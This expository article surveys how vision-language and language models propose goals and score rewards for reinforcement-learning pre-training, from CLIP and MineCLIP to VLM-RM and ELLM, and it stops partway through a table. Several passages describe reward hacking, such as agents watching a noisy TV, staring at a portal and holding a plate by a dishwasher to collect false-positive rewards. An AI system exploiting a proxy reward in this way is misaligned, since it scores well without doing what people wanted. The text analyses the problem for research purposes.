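# Vision-language models as a source of goals and rewards for reinforcement-learning pre-training

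## Pre-training an agent before it has a task

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a physics simulation or a real room, and after each step it receives a number, the reward, which it is trained to increase. In RL pre-training, the agent practises in an environment before anyone has supplied a reward for a particular task, in the hope that it will later learn or perform such tasks better. For years, researchers usually had the agent practise whatever was new to it. Since 2022, they have also tried using models trained on human text and images to propose goals and judge whether the agent has reached them. How useful this is depends on whether people would choose the proposed goals and whether the rewards the models give measure success at them.

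### Policies, rewards and the point of practising early

Take a robot arm at a table. At each time step *t* it receives an observation, for instance a camera image, and chooses an action, such as moving its gripper two centimetres to the left. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy, usually a neural network whose weights the training adjusts. Training aims at the return, which is the sum of all rewards still to come, with distant ones counting for less. In the notation of Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, the return is

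$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, r(o_{t+k}, a_{t+k})$$

where *o* is the observation, *a* the action, *r* the reward and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that lies ten steps ahead counts for about 0.35 now.

Someone has to write the reward that an agent learns from. For a robot arm that must put a cup on a shelf, the easy choice is a reward of 1 when the cup is on the shelf and 0 otherwise. But an arm that moves at random may never put the cup there, and then it has nothing to learn from. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested agents in a simulated maze of nine rooms with a reward only in the last, and agents trained on that reward alone never found it in any trial. A finer reward, with points for steps such as moving towards the cup or touching it, guides the agent better, but an engineer has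 to design it afresh for each task.

Pre-training is meant to let one round of exploration serve many tasks. *Behavior From the Void* (Liu and Abbeel, 2021) describes the usual setup, in which the agent trains for a long period without any task reward, then for a short period with the reward of a downstream task, and is judged by how quickly it adapts. In *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) let simulated bodies explore once and only afterwards supplied rewards for standing, walking, running and flipping. Their agent performed nearly as well as one that had received the task rewards throughout training.

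### Novelty as a stand-in for a task

Without a task, the algorithm still needs a reward to maximise. A novelty bonus rewards the agent for reaching states that are new to it or hard for it to predict. In the version Burda and colleagues tested, a second network predicts the result of each action, and the agent's reward is the size of the prediction error. The error is large in states the agent has seldom visited. As the predictor improves there, the bonus shrinks and the agent goes to other states.

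Later methods measure novelty or variety differently:

- APT, from Liu and Abbeel, turns each observation into a vector and pays the agent when that vector lies far from its nearest neighbours among those already collected.
- Plan2Explore, from Sekar and colleagues, trains several predictors side by side and steers the agent towards places where it expects them to disagree.
- DIAYN, which Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced, gives the agent a random skill number at the start of each episode and pays it for visiting states from which another network can guess the number.

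These methods can work surprisingly well. Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone, without seeing the score, and the best-performing design collected more points than a random player in 75% of 48 Atari games. They explain that game designers lay out their games so that new things lie in the direction of progress. In Breakout, for example, hitting more bricks makes the remaining pattern less familiar, so a curious agent scores points by seeking novelty. When novelty doesn't lead to a higher score, a curious agent can do worse than one that presses buttons at random. Ordinary kitchens aren't designed like these games, so a curious agent in one may not learn useful tasks such as washing the dishes.

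The best-known failure is the noisy TV. Suppose the environment contains a screen that shows a random image whenever the agent presses a button. The agent has nothing to learn from the images, but its prediction error never falls, so it keeps earning the bonus. Burda and colleagues put such a TV in their maze, and it slowed learning drastically, though some agents still reached the goal in long enough runs. Prediction error is a proxy reward here, meaning a measurable reward that stands in for what people want, in this case learning, but can diverge from it. Reward hacking is scoring high on the proxy without achieving what it was meant to measure. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes watching the TV as a reward-hacking policy.

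Plan2Explore partly solves the problem of random noise. Given enough samples of a random screen, its predictors all settle on the same average image, so their disagreement shrinks towards zero and the agent is no longer rewarded for watching. The larger difficulty remains, which is that most of what an agent could learn is useless. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that works through every possible arrangement of the furniture in a house. Each arrangement is new, so solving the noise problem would not help. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) makes the same point in terms of information. A full description of an environment typically takes an intractably large or even infinite number of bits, so an agent that gathers them indiscriminately may collect irrelevant ones for its whole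 lifetime.

DIAYN's simulated bodies learned to run and do backflips, but also to fall over and land on their faces. Its four-legged "ant" learned to walk along many kinds of curve but never in a straight line. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that slight differences in states are enough to tell two skills apart without making them meaningfully different. Their remedy is to make each skill as random as possible, which pushes the skills further apart but does not favor walking over falling. In Minecraft, where seeking novelty does not direct an agent toward any particular behavior, Nam, Lee and colleagues (2023) found in *LiFT* that APT made an agent worse at basic tasks.

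### Two jobs for a pretrained model

People explore more selectively. Du and colleagues point out that a person new to a video game already knows that keys open doors and that snakes may be enemies, and explores much less effectively when an experimenter removes these cues. *OMNI* (2023) argues that models trained on large amounts of human-made data have learned some of this sense of what is worth trying. A language model can express it in words, but connecting those words to camera images requires a vision-language model (VLM), which is trained on images or video together with text.

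VLMs come in two kinds that matter here. A contrastive VLM has two encoders, one that turns an image into a vector and one that does the same for a sentence. The standard example is OpenAI's CLIP, trained on pairs of images and captions so that the vectors of a matching pair point in similar directions and those of a mismatched pair do not. The score for an image vector *u* and a text vector *v* is their cosine similarity:

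$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths. To use the cosine as a reward, a researcher feeds the robot's current camera image to one encoder and the sentence "the cup is on the shelf" to the other, and gives the agent the result at every step. This measures how well the image and sentence match, based on the captions the model saw in training, but doesn't check where the cup is.

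A generative VLM, such as Google's Gemini, reads images or video and answers in text. A researcher can ask it whether the cup is on the shelf and convert "yes" into a reward of 1 and "no" into 0, or show it two images and ask which is nearer to the goal. *GoalLadder* (Zakharov and Whiteson, 2025) uses such comparisons. Because the VLM's answers are sometimes wrong, the method combines them in a rating system like the one used for chess players, so that no single answer decides which state counts as progress.

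Du and colleagues observe that any method in which an agent practises goals has to define a distribution of goals and a reward function for each goal. Researchers used to write most of this by hand for each environment, but a language model or vision-language model (VLM) can take over either or both jobs. As goal proposer, the model chooses the tasks the agent practises. For example, Nam and colleagues give a language model a list of nearby objects, and from a cow and a bucket it produces "milk a cow". As judge, the model supplies the VLM reward, which is a reward computed from a VLM's judgement of the agent's observations against a stated goal. A person can also write the goals and leave the scoring to a VLM, or a language model can propose goals that ordinary game code then checks.

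### What the agent maximises, and where it can go wrong

With both jobs in the hands of models, pre-training looks for the policy π that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g)} \Big( \sum_{t} \gamma^t \, r_{\text{VLM}}(o_t, g) \Big)$$

The objective sums the discounted VLM rewards over one attempt τ at a goal *g*, averages that sum over the policy's attempts at *g*, and then averages over goals, weighting each by how often the proposer *P* produces it. Nam and colleagues maximise a similar objective, a plain sum over a fixed list of proposed instructions, with each reward computed from a short video clip instead of a single image.

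What people want from pre-training is better described by another quantity:

$$J^*(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim P^*}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g)} \; S(\tau, g)$$

Here *P\** is the distribution of goals people would choose, and *S* is 1 if the attempt achieved the goal and 0 otherwise. Nobody can compute *J\** for an open-ended environment, so *J* is used instead. Du and colleagues state that behaviour that maximises such a stand-in should also maximise the reward people care about. *J* can fail this condition in two ways. The goal gap is the difference between the proposer's goals, *P*, and the goals people want, *P\**. The reward gap is the difference between the VLM reward and true success, *S*.

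Suppose a household robot practises in the kitchen after dinner. Its proposer suggests "put the dirty plates in the dishwasher", which is what the family would have asked for, but its VLM gives a high score to any image in which plates and an open dishwasher appear close together. The robot learns to hold a plate in front of the open door and collect the score at every step. These rewards are false positives, because the robot receives them without achieving the goal. In this case there is a large reward gap but no goal gap. Now suppose the proposer suggests "stack the chairs on the table", and the VLM gives a reward only when the chairs are stacked. The robot learns to stack the chairs reliably, but the family wanted them left on the floor. Reward rises throughout training in both cases, so the reward curve reveals neither fault. A more accurate VLM would fix only the first.

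The goal gap is easier to inspect, since people can read the proposed goals before the robot moves. The reward gap shows only in behaviour, and training tends to widen it, because an algorithm that searches for high scores will also find those the VLM gives by mistake. A VLM's accuracy on images of ordinary attempts is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on what a trained policy does. Even on recordings of expert robot demonstrations, Adeniji and colleagues found that scores from three different models were noisy and did not rise smoothly as the task neared completion.

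They concluded that such rewards may be good enough for pre-training even if they are too unreliable to define a task, because later training with a correct task reward can repair the damage. That seems right, but an agent put to work straight after pre-training gets no such correction, and later training cannot undo harm that a real robot does during practice.

### Measuring whether the practice was relevant

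Nobody can observe *P\** directly, so each study needs some measure of whether its agent practised human-relevant tasks, meaning those people would want an agent to be able to do. Studies use three measures, which do not all measure the same thing.

The most common measure is success on tasks that researchers wrote. Nam and colleagues chose eight for Minecraft, including milking a cow, shearing a sheep and killing a zombie, and counted successes over 20 attempts at each. The result is clear and repeatable, but it gives no credit for anything off the list. In Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, the language model that Du and colleagues used sometimes produced the goal of building a house. The goal is sensible, but the game does not allow it, and a tally of the game's own achievements gives no credit for it. The test scene can also make a suitable goal obvious. In the Minecraft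 study, a likely target stood in front of the agent during training, often with a fitting tool already in the agent's hand, which limited the scope for irrelevant proposals.

A second measure is how quickly the agent learns later tasks. Adeniji and colleagues pre-trained a simulated robot arm on VLM rewards combined with Plan2Explore's novelty bonus, then trained it further on tasks from RLBench, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks, with rewards computed from the simulator. They compared its progress with that of an arm trained from scratch and one pre-trained on novelty alone. This measure comes closer to usefulness, but an agent can learn faster for reasons unrelated to the goals it practised. In one control, they replaced the instructions with snippets of Shakespeare. Without the novelty bonus, these agents did about as well in later training as agents pre-trained on relevant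 instructions. With the bonus, they fell far behind. Eysenbach and colleagues fine-tuned whichever skill already scored best on the task. This is a fair way to use a repertoire, but a good result may come from one good skill among many useless ones.

The remaining measure is to ask people. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) has a person look at a segment of behaviour and either mark it irrelevant or assign it to a category such as running. The paper uses these labels mainly to train the agent, but they could also serve as a score. In principle, no measure gets closer to *P\**. But labelling takes people's time, and in most of the experiments a program replaced the person and derived its labels from the benchmark's own task rewards, so "relevant" again meant "on the researchers' list". In the one experiment with real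 people, the researchers themselves gave 400 labels in about 20 minutes, in a simple two-dimensional navigation world. Their labels disagreed with the simulated ones 30% of the time. The paper attributes this partly to randomness in both sets of labels and, more importantly, to mismatches between the hand-written reward and human judgement. A program that disagrees with people this often about where a dot has travelled should not be trusted much to judge whether a kitchen is tidy. Even real people, if they judge only recorded behaviour, cannot mark the agent down for a useful task it never attempted.

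## 2022–2023: Rewards from matching images to text

Nobody trained CLIP to judge robots. In 2022 several research groups tried its scores as rewards anyway, because a sentence is much easier to write than a reward function. Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell (2022), in *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language*, began with the simplest version. "Zero-shot" means that the model gets no further training on the task at hand. The reward at each step was the dot product of CLIP's vectors for the camera image *I* and the goal sentence *g*:

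$$r_t = E_I(I_t) \cdot E_L(g)$$

This was enough to teach an agent to balance a simulated double pendulum. The score for "inverted pendulum" rose as the pendulum swung up from either side. The agent did slightly better than one trained on the benchmark's own reward, but the researchers attributed the difference to chance.

The same reward failed when the goal depended on the positions of objects. When the goal was a yellow object close to a blue one, the score rose as the objects approached each other but fell in the last image, where they were closest. An agent that maximised this score would stop short of the goal. CLIP could identify which objects were in an image but not how they were arranged, and agents trained on its unmodified score could not learn to push, stack or place objects.

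Mahmoudieh and colleagues therefore built captions about positions and trained a new model on them:

1. A simulated arm moved at random among objects while a program saved the images.
2. For each object phrase, such as "red block", the program computed which part of the image contributed most to CLIP's match with the phrase, and took the strongest point as the object's position.
3. Simple rules turned positions into captions. One block is "on the right of" another, for instance, if its horizontal coordinate is larger.
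4. The researchers trained a CLIP-style model on these images and captions. During reinforcement learning it compared each new image with the goal sentence and with several wrong sentences. The agent received 1 if the goal sentence scored highest and 0 otherwise.

With this reward, agents learned three tasks (pushing two pucks together, stacking blocks and placing one block beside another) about as well as agents whose reward came from the objects' exact positions. An agent trained on curiosity also pushed the pucks together, but then began to separate them again. However, the researchers had to know the object names in advance and write a rule for every spatial relation, which brings back some of the manual work that a language reward was supposed to save.

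### Rewarding the change instead of the scene

Much of what CLIP encodes about an image has nothing to do with the task. The colour of the kitchen, the lighting and the robot's own arm all affect the score. Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, tried to cancel these by comparing changes. Write ψ for the encoder, *X*₀ and *X*ₜ for the robot's first and current images, and *G*₀ and *G*f for descriptions of the starting point and the goal. The score is

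$$\phi_t = \cos\big(\psi(X_t)-\psi(X_0),\; \psi(G_f)-\psi(G_0)\big)$$

It takes the dot product of the change in the robot's scene and the change the user asked for, then divides by the lengths of both. A user can ask for an open microwave by supplying two pictures from the internet, one of a closed microwave and one of an open one. Subtraction removes whatever the two pictures share and whatever stays the same in the robot's kitchen.

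This worked fairly well with pictures as goals but hardly at all with text. In one test on a simulated kitchen, Cui and colleagues ranked recorded frames by their score and checked whether the top 25 showed the finished task. With internet pictures as goals, 60.7% of them did. With text goals, for which the researchers used the distance between the two changes instead of their cosine, the figure was 9.8%, slightly below the 11.4% expected from picking frames at random. They also trained a policy on recorded attempts, using scores from picture goals as its reward. It reached about 91% of expert performance, compared with 81% for plain imitation of the recordings. The method also needed a clear view, often with the robot arm removed from the image, and the researchers limited it to tasks that change how an object looks, not where it is.

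### MineCLIP: learning the match from players' videos

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *MineDojo*, addressed CLIP's weaknesses by training it further on videos of Minecraft, the agent's own environment. Players narrate their games on YouTube, so the videos come with rough captions. The researchers took 640,000 clips of up to 16 seconds, with the words spoken at the time, and trained a version of CLIP, called MineCLIP, to score 16 consecutive frames against a sentence instead of a single image. Several frames can show an action, such as shearing a sheep, that may be ambiguous in one. The order of the frames mattered a good deal for some tasks. Agents trained with a version of MineCLIP that took order into account succeeded in 83.5% of attempts at hunting a cow, while those trained with a version that averaged the frames never succeeded.

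To turn the score into a reward, Fan and colleagues compared the goal with other sentences. For "shear a sheep" the alternatives included "milk a cow" and "hunt a sheep". MineCLIP gives a probability *P* that the clip shows the goal and not one of the alternatives, and with *N* sentences in total the reward is

$$r = \max\left(P - \tfrac{1}{N},\, 0\right)$$

With four sentences, pure guessing would give each a probability of 0.25. The reward is the amount by which *P* exceeds 0.25, so a clip with *P* = 0.7 gets 0.45 and one with *P* = 0.2 gets nothing. When the researchers used *P* itself as the reward, success at milking a cow fell from 64.5% to 8.6% and success at hunting one fell from 83.5% to zero, probably because the raw probability gives an agent a small reward at every step even when it does nothing useful.

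Stationary targets caused a different problem. Agents asked to find a Nether portal (a gateway to another part of the game) learned to stare at it from a distance instead of walking up to it, because the image already matched the text and moving closer gained them nothing. The researchers then rewarded only the improvement in probability, *Pₜ* − *Pₜ₋₁*. Ignoring discounting, these rewards add up to the last probability minus the first, so an agent that keeps staring earns nothing more. However, this version did badly on the animal tasks, with 7.6% for milking a cow. People had to choose the formula to suit the kind of task, so the reward was less automatic than it first appears.

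MineCLIP's role varied across the main results. On eight tasks whose success the game can check, such as milking cows and fighting zombies, agents received MineCLIP's score along the way plus a true reward from the game for finishing. Overall, they did about as well as agents with hand-written rewards, but results varied widely by task. MineCLIP agents succeeded 83.5% of the time at hunting cows, against 48.3% with hand-written rewards, but only 12.1% against 52.3% at shearing sheep. The paper reports no statistically significant difference, but with only eight tasks and such uneven results, this is weak evidence that the two are equally good. Agents given unmodified CLIP's score instead of MineCLIP's succeeded 0% of the time on all eight tasks. Agents with only the true reward for finishing succeeded 47.8% of the time at fighting a spider, so adding CLIP's score made performance worse on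 that task. The researchers suspect that Minecraft's blocky animals look too little like real ones.

On four "creative" tasks, such as digging a hole and laying a carpet, MineCLIP was the only source of reward and was also used to score the final results. Fan and colleagues first checked it against human judgment. Human judges put together 100 successful and 100 failed attempts at each task, and MineCLIP's labels matched theirs almost perfectly. But if an agent learned to exploit an error in MineCLIP, the same model would count the exploit as a success, so the 97.6% success rate reported for laying carpet may include false positives.

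One smaller experiment is closer to pre-training. The researchers took an agent trained on all twelve tasks and gave it two new ones, hunting a pig and harvesting spider string. At first it almost never succeeded at either. After a short period of further training with MineCLIP rewards, it succeeded in 46.0% and 36.5% of attempts, respectively. An agent trained from scratch with the same reward and the same amount of practice succeeded in 0% and 12.5%. Training on the twelve tasks therefore helped with related ones, although hunting pigs is fairly similar to hunting cows, one of the original tasks.

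### VLM-RM: one sentence and an unmodified CLIP

By 2023, plain CLIP with text goals had failed on spatial goals, in the simulated kitchen, and in Minecraft. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) argued in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* that the models had been too small. Their method, VLM-RM, returns to using the plain cosine similarity between an image and a single goal sentence as the reward. It does not train the vision-language model on the environment or use the true reward during learning.

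They added an optional correction, for which the user writes a second sentence. This baseline prompt describes the scene without the goal: "a humanoid robot" next to "a humanoid robot kneeling". Let *b*, *g* and *s* be the vectors of the baseline, the goal and the current image, all scaled to length 1. The line *L* through *b* and *g* represents the change from any humanoid robot to a kneeling one. The method moves *s* part or all of the way to its nearest point on that line, and then measures how far the result is from *g*:

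$$R(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L(s) + (1-\alpha)\,s - g\big\|^2$$

$$\mathrm{proj}_L(s) = b + \frac{(s-b)\cdot(g-b)}{\|g-b\|^2}\,(g-b)$$

The number α sets the strength of the correction. Setting α = 0 removes the projection and, since the vectors have length 1, makes the reward exactly the cosine. Setting α = 1 removes everything perpendicular to the line.

Real CLIP vectors have hundreds of components, but three are enough to show the effect. Suppose the first component represents whether there is a robot in the picture, the second whether it is kneeling, and the third the lighting. The baseline is *b* = (1, 0, 0) and the goal is *g* = (0.8, 0.6, 0). An image of the robot standing in normal light has the vector (1, 0, 0), the same as the baseline, and an image of it kneeling in odd light has the vector (0.48, 0.64, 0.6).

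The plain cosine between the standing robot and the goal is 1 × 0.8 = 0.80. For the kneeling robot, it is 0.48 × 0.8 + 0.64 × 0.6 = 0.77. The agent earns more for standing than for kneeling only because the light in the kneeling robot's image is unusual.

With full projection, the standing robot stays at *b*. Its squared distance from *g* is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40, which gives a reward of 1 − 0.20 = 0.80, as before. For the kneeling robot, *s* − *b* is (−0.52, 0.64, 0.6) and *g* − *b* is (−0.2, 0.6, 0). Their dot product is 0.488, and dividing it by 0.40 gives 1.22, so the projected point lies 1.22 times as far from *b* along the line as *g* does. Its squared distance from *g* is 0.22² × 0.40 ≈ 0.019, which gives a reward of about 0.99.

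| Image | Plain cosine (α = 0) | Half correction (α = 0.5) | Full projection (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing, normal light | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Kneeling, odd light | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The correction puts the two images in the right order. But it would also ignore the third component if that component tracked something important, such as whether the robot was about to fall. Rocamonde and colleagues say they cannot be sure the line captures everything relevant, so they leave α adjustable.

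They first tried the method on two classic control problems. In the first, agents learned to balance a pole on a cart with or without the correction. In the second, a car has to climb a hill, and CLIP's reward was highest in roughly the right place but too uneven elsewhere to learn from. They could not train a successful agent with the original bare line graphics, but when they redrew the scene with realistic textures, agents succeeded in every attempt at most settings of α.

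### The humanoid tasks

The main experiment used a simulated humanoid and eight poses, each described in one sentence. The simulator has no built-in reward for seven of the poses, so one of the paper's authors judged the results by watching 100 attempts per pose, counting an attempt as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of the time.

By this measure the robot succeeded in all 100 attempts at kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It managed hands on hips in 64% of attempts, and never stood on one leg or crossed its arms. The researchers think that standing on one leg may be physically impossible for this robot, which has round feet. They also suspect that CLIP could not distinguish hands on hips or crossed arms from ordinary standing, which looks similar. Rewording the prompts and adjusting the training did not help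 much.

These results are striking for a one-sentence reward, but the 100% figures are weaker evidence than they seem. For each pose, the researchers ran the training four times and judged only the saved policy with the highest CLIP reward. Another run might have given a different result. The only judge also knew the project well, and the researchers call their procedure "very basic" and possibly biased. Still, choosing the policy by its CLIP reward is a modest test of that reward, because the judge should have noticed if the top policy had earned a high reward without kneeling.

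The simulator's appearance also mattered, as the robot knelt in 36% of attempts with the original graphics, 91% with more realistic colours, and 100% once the camera was also better placed. The researchers obtained all eight headline results without the baseline prompt (α = 0). On the three poses that had failed, using the prompt for a weak correction made little difference, and a stronger correction made the results worse. The correction did bring CLIP's rewards for kneeling closer to human labels, especially with smaller models, but these experiments did not show that it benefits a trained humanoid.

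### From a similarity to a yes or no

A cosine is an awkward reward for another reason. Even a poor match usually gets a positive score, and no particular value means "done". Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, turned it into a binary reward, again with CLIP models that had no training on the environment. They compared the image *o* with the goal *l* and with other goals *l′* from a fixed list, using the softmax function to convert the similarities into probabilities:

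$$p = \frac{\exp\big(f(o)\cdot g(l)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{l'}\exp\big(f(o)\cdot g(l')/\tau\big)}, \qquad r = 1 \text{ if } p > \beta, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

Here *f* and *g* are the image and text encoders, and the sum includes the goal itself. The temperature τ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the result, and β is the threshold.

Suppose the goal is "lift the red duck" and the list holds two other goals. The image scores 0.30 for the duck, 0.25 for a blue cup and 0.20 for a book. With τ = 0.02, the duck's probability is about 0.92, which is above a threshold of 0.9, so the reward is 1. If the cup had scored 0.28, the duck's probability would have been about 0.73 and the reward 0, even though the image matched the duck just as well. The reward depends on the goal's lead over the alternatives, so it also depends on which alternatives are listed. If the list contains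 nothing about a duck lying on the floor, an image of one may pass as a lifted duck because no other sentence fits it better.

Baumli and colleagues trained agents in a simulated house, where they had to find, lift or move objects, and on an emulated Android phone, where they had to open apps. Each attempt ended as soon as the reward was 1, so agents could not collect the same mistaken reward repeatedly, as the agents staring at the portal did. A single false positive could still end an attempt as a supposed success. The researchers also recorded the true reward, which the agents never received. It rose with the VLM reward but stayed below it. The wording "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android" worked better than "Open [TASK]", probably because internet captions describe pictures rather than give orders.

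In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) asked a VLM directly whether an agent had completed its task. They gave Flamingo, a generative VLM with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), eight frames and a question such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" Without further training, its answers in a simulated house were close to guessing. The researchers then trained it on clips from more than 540,000 recorded attempts in which people had marked whether and when the agent succeeded.

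The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing gives 50%. On familiar tasks carried out by new agents, the trained Flamingo reached 85.0%, close to the roughly 88% agreement among human raters. On new tasks it fell to 59.3%. A detector built specially for that house fell to 49.9%, so Flamingo's broad training helped, but 59.3% is far too low for an agent meant to practise new goals. Flamingo was more robust to visual changes. On a real robot arm that handled gears, switching to a different camera lowered its accuracy by less than 10 percentage points on each task, compared with 11 to 48 points for the specialised detectors.

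Du, Konyushkova and colleagues also used Flamingo's answers to train the arm, but only by filtering human demonstrations. The arm learned to imitate the ones Flamingo classed as successful, and the resulting policies succeeded in 55% to 75% of attempts, depending on the gear. A false positive in this setup adds a failed demonstration to the training set, but the arm can't learn to produce more false positives, as it could in reinforcement learning with Flamingo's answers as the reward. Later reward models trained on robot video moved closer to that harder use.

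### Do larger models close the reward gap?

Both of the CLIP papers from 2023 report that larger models give better rewards. Rocamonde and colleagues compared four CLIP models on a single task, kneeling, with two training runs per model. They measured two things. One was the distance between CLIP's rewards and human labels for a set of images:

$$D = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the rewards and the labels. *D* is 0 when they agree perfectly and about 0.71 when they are unrelated. It shrank smoothly as the models grew. The other measure was whether the trained robot actually knelt, and this did not change smoothly at all. With each of the three smaller models the success rate was 0%, and with the largest it was 100%. Better agreement with human labels was thus a poor guide to when training would start to work.

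The images for the first measure came from a training run with the largest model, so they leave out the odd poses that a robot might reach while maximising a worse reward. The models also differed in training data as well as size, since the smallest came from OpenAI and the other three from a separate project.

Baumli and colleagues tested models from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters in the simulated house. On a fixed set of recorded attempts, larger models had better precision (the share of rewards that were given for real successes) at a given recall (the share of successes that were rewarded). Agents trained on the larger models' rewards also earned more true reward on goals they had not practised. This is the stronger of the two results because it covers many tasks and connects the models' accuracy on recordings with what agents learned.

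More training data did not always help. Cui and colleagues compared CLIP, which was trained on about 400 million images, with two image-only models trained on about 15 million. CLIP was the best of the three in the simulated kitchen. In home videos of people opening doors, drawers and laptops, it was only marginally better than guessing, and the other two did much better. The goals in that test were pictures, so the result is only weak evidence about text goals, but it suggests that a larger model can be worse at the particular comparison a reward needs.

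Agents learned from the VLM reward in both scaling studies, so the evidence goes beyond accuracy on recordings. But both studies varied the size of the VLM, and neither varied how hard the agent searched for high scores. Testing that would mean keeping the VLM fixed, training for much longer or with a stronger algorithm, and checking whether true success eventually falls while the VLM reward keeps rising. Baumli and colleagues looked for such a fall and did not see one "within the training budget". Rocamonde and colleagues leave robustness against this kind of pressure to future work. These results suggest that larger models narrowed the reward gap for the agents of 2023, but whether they would narrow it for agents better at finding the VLM's mistakes was still open. Soon afterwards, false positive rewards became a subject of research in their own right.

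Some of the gap comes from the task description rather than from size. Rocamonde and colleagues point out that a reward will be wrong if the sentence leaves out part of what the person wants, and that this risk grows as tasks become harder to describe in one sentence. For example, a model that perfectly judged whether an image matched "the plates are in the dishwasher" would give full reward even if the plates were broken.

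None of these experiments tested the goal gap, because people chose every goal the agents practised. Researchers chose the humanoid's eight poses, the block arrangements and the list of Android apps. Fan and colleagues came closest to letting a model choose the goals. Their benchmark of creative Minecraft tasks included 302 that GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, wrote after seeing a few examples. But the researchers themselves picked the twelve tasks they used for training.

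## 2023: Goals proposed by a language model

A language model trained on game guides, recipes and household advice learns which actions go with which objects and, to some extent, which are worth doing. For example, it learns that people chop down trees but don't drink them. Du and colleagues argue that such a model's suggestions should steer an agent towards behaviour people would find useful, without anyone listing that behaviour in advance. *OMNI* makes a similar argument, based on the fact that people write about what interests or bores them.

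Text may not be a good guide to what people want an agent to practise, though it plausibly records much of what they do and value. People seldom mention ordinary things like closing the fridge door, and they write at length about crimes and accidents. Du and colleagues also warn that language models pick up social biases, which could end up in the goals.

### From a description of the scene to a reward

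Du and colleagues wanted goals that were varied, made sense and were possible in the agent's current situation. Their method, ELLM (Exploring with LLMs, or large language models), works as follows in the game Crafter:

1. A program reads the game's internal state and fills in a template, such as "You see plant, tree, and skeleton." It adds what the agent is carrying and whether it is hungry or hurt.
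2. The program sends this description to Codex, a language model from OpenAI, with a list of the verbs the agent can use, two worked examples and the question "What do you do?"
3. Codex replies with a list of goals, such as "chop tree" and "attack skeleton". The program deletes any that the agent has already achieved in the current episode, meaning one run of the game.
4. The agent acts, and the program describes the action in the same kind of words, for instance "chop tree".
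5. A smaller language model, SentenceBERT, turns that description and each remaining goal into vectors, and the program computes their cosine similarities.

If *cₜ* is the description of the action, *g*₁ to *gₖ* are the goals and *E* is SentenceBERT's encoder, the reward is

$$r_t = \Delta_t \text{ if } \Delta_t > T, \text{ otherwise } 0, \qquad \Delta_t = \max_{i=1,\dots,k} \cos\big(E(c_t), E(g_i)\big)$$

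where *T* is a threshold. Suppose *T* is 0.9 and the agent chops a tree while "chop tree" is on the list. The words match exactly, so the similarity and the reward are both 1. If it chops another tree in the same episode, that goal is gone. The closest one left may be "attack skeleton", with a similarity of perhaps 0.4, and the agent gets nothing. When Du and colleagues removed this filter, agents kept repeating a few easy goals.

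The method compares two pieces of text, one of them generated by game code, so there is less room for error than when CLIP scores an image. Some errors remain because the program counts an action as successful if the agent tries it in front of the right object. An agent could be rewarded for mining stone, for example, even if it lacks the pickaxe needed to do so.

### Six achievements out of 22

Crafter has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making an iron pickaxe. In the original game, a single "do" action attacks zombies and eats plants, so the agent doesn't have to learn what to do with each object. Du and colleagues replaced it with combinations of verbs and nouns, which raised the number of actions from 17 to 260 and let the agent attempt nonsensical actions such as drinking a furnace. They also made enemies easier to kill and crafting tables require fewer materials, but the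 methods ranked in the same order without these changes.

Over five training runs, ELLM agents unlocked about six achievements per episode on average. Agents trained with APT, a bonus based on prediction error, or a reward for any new verb–noun goal averaged fewer than three. Agents trained with an oracle, which proposed only valid goals and checked them exactly, averaged about nine.

The most useful comparison is between ELLM and the agents rewarded for any new goal. Those agents' rewards were based on exact checks and, like ELLM's, were given only once per goal in each episode, but the agents received the same reward for drinking a tree as for chopping one. They did much worse than ELLM despite having the more accurate reward, which suggests that ELLM did better because of its choice of goals.

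Benefits on later tasks were harder to get. When the researchers continued training the same agents on seven new tasks, the agents often forgot what they had learned, including how to move around and interact with objects. The researchers got better results by training a new agent and taking half of its random exploratory actions from the pre-trained policy. With this approach, ELLM was the only method with some success on all seven tasks. The version that received its goals as input did best on average, but the researchers also gave it the sequence of subgoals each task required. Results varied widely between tasks and between runs.

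### Were the suggestions sensible?

Du and colleagues also sorted the goals into four groups, both as Codex suggested them and as the agent earned rewards for them:

| Kind of goal | Share of suggestions | Share of rewarded goals |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible and achievable, such as chopping a tree | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Wrong for the situation, such as making a table without wood | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| Against common sense, such as mining grass | 16.4% | 32.4% |
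| Impossible in the game, such as placing lava | 5.0% | 0% |

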